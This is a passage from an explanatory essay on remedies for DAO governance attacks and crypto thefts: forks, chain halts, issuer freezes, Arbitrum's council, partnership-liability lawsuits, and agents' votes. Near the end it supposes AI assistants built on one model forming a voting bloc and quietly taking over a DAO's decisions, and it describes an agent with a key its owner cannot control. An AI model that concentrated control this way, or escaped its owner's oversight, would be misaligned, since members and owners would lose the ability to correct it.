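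Sun also had a fair complaint, since he had bought the stake legally and the witnesses had disabled it without asking token holders. A fork lets each side keep a version of the system and leaves users to choose between them, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

### How Ethereum took back a theft

Ethereum split in 2016 after a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that had raised $150 million. A thief used a bug in the fund's code to take about 3.6 million ETH, then worth $50 million to $60 million. Manzano Kharman and Smyth write that developers dropped a first plan to block the stolen ETH because it contained a bug. The alleged thief had also threatened to bribe the network's operators to ignore the plan.

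Ethereum's developers then proposed rewriting the ledger to move the ETH without the thief's private key. Most users accepted the change. Those who refused kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, which has a much smaller following, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. The rescue was possible because The DAO's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the ETH for several weeks.

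### What a fork leaves behind

Steem was a whole blockchain that held most of what its users cared about, whereas a typical DAO is only a set of contracts on someone else's blockchain. The members of the hypothetical DAO could republish its code and give everyone except the newcomer their old balance. They would then have 899 tokens and an honest majority, but the $50,000 would still be in the old contracts. To get it back, they would have to persuade Ethereum's users to rewrite the ledger again, and a small DAO could not expect them to agree.

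Forking a whole blockchain has limits too. A company that issues dollar tokens keeps one dollar in reserve for each. A fork creates two copies of every token but leaves only one dollar to back them, so the company has to choose which copy to honor. Its choice can decide which fork survives. Bitcoin held in reserve for tokens on another blockchain raises the same problem. Web addresses and brand names stay with whoever controls them. As Manzano Kharman and Smyth point out, a fork can reverse the record of a vote, but an attacker may already have cashed out.

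A fork also works only if members know which accounts to leave out. This is easy with one newcomer who bought 101 tokens, but much harder with the 150 silent holders whose assistants run on the same model, because they are genuine members with a right to their balances. If the new DAO copies those balances, it also recreates the voting bloc.

### Halting a chain and freezing tokens

Operators can act much faster than a community can fork. In October 2022 the validators of BNB Chain stopped the whole network during a $570 million theft. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) notes that the halt limited the losses but also suspended everyone else's business, as the halt of Cosmos Hub did after the Neutron vote.

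Issuers can be more precise, because they can block a single account from moving their tokens. A hack shows how quickly they can respond, although it did not involve a captured vote. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971 million of its dollar tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Together they froze 28 percent of the stolen funds. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) gives a higher total, also from TRM Labs, for roughly the first hour. The thieves also had about $2.4 billion in ETH and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

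Some networks can move even those assets. In April 2026 a thief stole about $292 million from the Kelp DAO project and sent 30,766 ETH of the proceeds, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum. Three days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council moved that ETH to an address that only Arbitrum's DAO could control. The council can change Arbitrum's core contracts if nine of its twelve members agree. It gave itself the power to send a transaction in the thief's name, used that power once and removed it, in a single step.

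The council froze stolen funds again on 30 October, a day after the Binance theft, securing 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). In December the DAO's vote on giving these assets to Binance reached its quorum, with 160.6 million ARB in favor and 150 million needed (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026)). The thieves had held almost half the ARB needed for that quorum, so the freeze protected the DAO's votes as well as Binance's money.

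These powers also matter when an AI agent keeps its private key in sealed hardware. Its owner may be unable to take the money back, but an issuer could freeze the agent's dollar tokens, and Arbitrum's council could move its ETH without the key. Neither could freeze or move the assets of an agent that holds them in bitcoin, whose blockchain has no such council.

### Is a system that people can halt still decentralized?

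Critics object that a blockchain is less decentralized than advertised if a few people can override it. Brooks (2026) raised this objection to the October recovery in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*. Such powers are fairly common. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found working functions for freezing funds on 16 and code that could freeze funds with only small changes on another 19.

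Emergency powers are also a target. Attackers posed as a trading firm, met contributors to the exchange Drift at conferences, and eventually tricked its Security Council into signing approvals in advance. Those signatures gave them control of the exchange, and on 1 April 2026 they took about $285 million in 12 minutes. Drift had no timelock on the council's decisions.

The exchange Balancer shows what can happen without such powers. Some of its trading pools could be paused only for a limited time after launch. When an attacker found a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the pools still within that period but could do nothing for older ones with the same kind of design.

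The critics are right about the label, because if nine people can move anyone's ETH, users depend on those nine people. Travers Smith suspects that many Arbitrum users didn't know this. That is a reason to disclose and limit the power, but not necessarily to abolish it. A power to pause is less dangerous than a power to move funds, because someone who steals the keys to it can cause disruption but can't take the money.

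Users seem divided about emergency interventions. Elem and Talmon used software to score the tone of 271 posts on the subject from −1 to +1, and the average was +0.028. Such software counts positive and negative words and can easily misread an argument, so the result shows little more than the lack of a strong consensus.

### Who is liable for what a DAO does?

A plaintiff needs someone to sue. Under US law, people who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without registering it or even meaning to, and each partner can be personally liable for its debts. Two lawsuits in California have applied this idea to DAOs.

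In the first, people who lost money in a theft from bZx, a lending and trading project, argued that everyone who held its governance token was a partner. The court let the claim go ahead in 2023, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023).

The project had by then become Ooki DAO, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had sued it for offering illegal trading. The regulator delivered the lawsuit through a help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 it lost by default. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO's website shut down. The regulator had counted token holders as members only if they voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from taking part.

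The second lawsuit, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, came from an investor who had lost money on Lido's token. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Lido DAO could be a general partnership. He found it plausible that the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had "jointly carried on the DAO's business for profit" (The Defiant, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) and ForkLog also name Dragonfly among the possible partners.

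ForkLog reports that Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund, warned that even a forum post might now make someone liable. His warning goes further than the ruling, which concerned large investors accused of taking an active role in management. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true and did not decide who had to pay.

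The risk of liability is still real enough to affect governance. An anonymous attacker has little to fear from a lawsuit, but a delegate who votes under a real name is easy to find. If careful members stop voting to avoid liability, turnout falls and control becomes cheaper to buy.

### What a legal entity changes

A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, recommends turning a DAO into a legal entity that protects its members. Jennings responded to the Lido ruling with "It's time to DUNA". Wyoming introduced the DUNA, or decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, in 2024 as a legal form for groups of at least 100 members. A DUNA can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name, and members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it or vote. It may earn money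 but can't pay dividends. Uniswap's DUNI is an example of a DUNA.

This makes voting safer for honest members and lets a judge address an order to the entity. It doesn't make the vote harder to capture, because whoever controls the tokens can usually direct the entity too.

Arbitrum's experience shows that rescued money can attract lawsuits. The US analytics industry and courts often link large crypto thefts to North Korea, and people with unpaid US court judgments against that country claimed the ETH from the Kelp theft. Their lawyer posted a notice on the DAO's forum, dated nine days after the council moved the ETH. The notice forbade the DAO to transfer it and warned that disobeying would be contempt of court (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). It listed judgments of about $877 million before interest, more than twelve times the value of the ETH.

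ForkLog reported that the court papers treated Arbitrum DAO as a general partnership. Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* warned that council members, voters and even ordinary token holders could be personally liable if the ETH moved too soon. These creditors had nobody to serve with a notice while the thief held the ETH.

### Mango Markets and the limits of a settlement

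A DAO can also negotiate with an attacker, but its vote doesn't bind prosecutors. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of the trading platform Mango Markets' governance token and borrowed about $110 million against it. Mango's members then approved a deal that let him keep the rest if he returned about $67 million, and they promised not to seek a criminal investigation.

The US government charged Eisenberg anyway, and in April 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 the trial judge overturned the convictions. The judge found that New York was the wrong place to try two of the charges, and that the evidence for the third did not show that Eisenberg had lied to Mango.

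The decision suggests that an attacker who openly uses a badly designed rule may be harder to convict than one who deceives people. If so, a misleading proposal like the one at Tornado Cash would make a stronger fraud case than the disputed vote at Compound, where members could read what Humpy wanted.

### Who answers for a vote cast by an AI agent?

An AI agent can't be a partner in a DAO, because a partnership is an association of persons and US law doesn't treat software as a person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies, and would hold people responsible for harm caused by those systems. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the EU has not adopted the idea.

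Responsibility therefore has to fall on a person or company. Under the law in most US states, a program can form a contract even if no human reviews it, and the person who uses the program is normally bound by it. Applied to a DAO, this rule would make the owner answerable for the agent's vote. That is reasonable if the owner told the agent what to do. It is less clear what should happen if a model update changed the vote, since the owner didn't know about the change and the supplier may not have intended it.

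Agents could also expose people to liability they have so far avoided. The hypothetical DAO's 150 silent holders are currently passive investors. If they turn on assistants that vote on every proposal and comment on the forum, a court might decide that the holders are taking an active part in the business. None of the cases above tested this.

Even a clear rule would help only if someone could trace the agent to its owner. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards specific to AI agents had been finalized. If the owner can't be found, or can't control an agent whose key is in sealed hardware, a threat of contempt of court has no effect on the agent.

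### Minutes to take the money, weeks to get it back

Elem and Talmon compared response times in 52 well-documented emergencies. Where a few key holders could act alone, they typically stopped the damage in about 30 minutes. Councils needed 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. The table adds the cases described above.

| Remedy | Time it took | People it needs | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
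| Pause by key holders | about 30 minutes | a few trusted people who are awake | assets that have already left |
| Freeze by an issuer | about 40 minutes after the Binance theft | a company willing to act | ETH and bitcoin |
| Action by a council | 60 to 90 minutes, but one and three days at Arbitrum | enough members who agree | assets on other blockchains |
| Fork | 18 days for Hive, about 30 days for Gnosis Chain | operators and users who switch | outside assets and names |
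| Court order | weeks to about a year | someone who can be made to obey | keys held by anonymous attackers |

Attackers are usually faster than the people trying to stop them. Beanstalk lost its assets in a single transaction, Drift lost its in 12 minutes, and the active phase of the Neutron attack lasted about 24 minutes. *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post about Elem and Talmon's research, reports that people tried to intervene for 80.6 percent of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5 percent.

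Elem and Talmon estimate the expected cost of an emergency power as

*C* + Σ *P*(*h*) × (*T* × *D*(*h*) + *B*),

where *C* is the lasting cost of giving someone the power, *P*(*h*) the probability of an attack of type *h*, *T* the time needed to stop it, *D*(*h*) the damage per unit of time and *B* the disruption to everyone else. Suppose an attacker drains the hypothetical DAO's $50,000 at $1,000 a minute. Key holders who act after 30 minutes save $20,000. A council that acts after 90 minutes saves nothing, and neither does a vote a week later. The formula would charge the vote with far greater damage than the council, although the treasury was empty after 50 minutes in both cases. Past that point, extra speed helps only if the attacker has not yet cashed out.

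Hiding or selling stolen assets takes longer than taking them, so a quick freeze can give slower remedies time to work. After the Balancer theft, a committee halted withdrawals from Gnosis Chain, and a fork about a month later recovered $9.4 million still there. Courts can also order a company to recover assets through a weakness in its code. About a year after the $320 million Wormhole theft of 2022, the English High Court ordered the company behind the application Oasis to move stolen assets out of it through a known flaw. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order from Abu Dhabi's courts within weeks (DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*), but such an order works only on people and companies that obey it.

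Software can respond to a captured vote before any human does. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, which simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a rule a project has set. The Ethereum-based network Linea adopted it in January 2026. A DAO could use such a rule to limit daily withdrawals from its treasury, even after a valid vote, as long as the same vote couldn't also remove the rule.

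All of these responses start when someone notices a problem, usually because money is moving. A captor that stays, pays itself modestly and wins every vote may never be noticed. If assistants built on one model gradually take over a DAO's decisions, there may be no stolen assets to freeze and no thief to sue. Members who object could then only try to persuade the assistants' owners to take back their votes, or leave.
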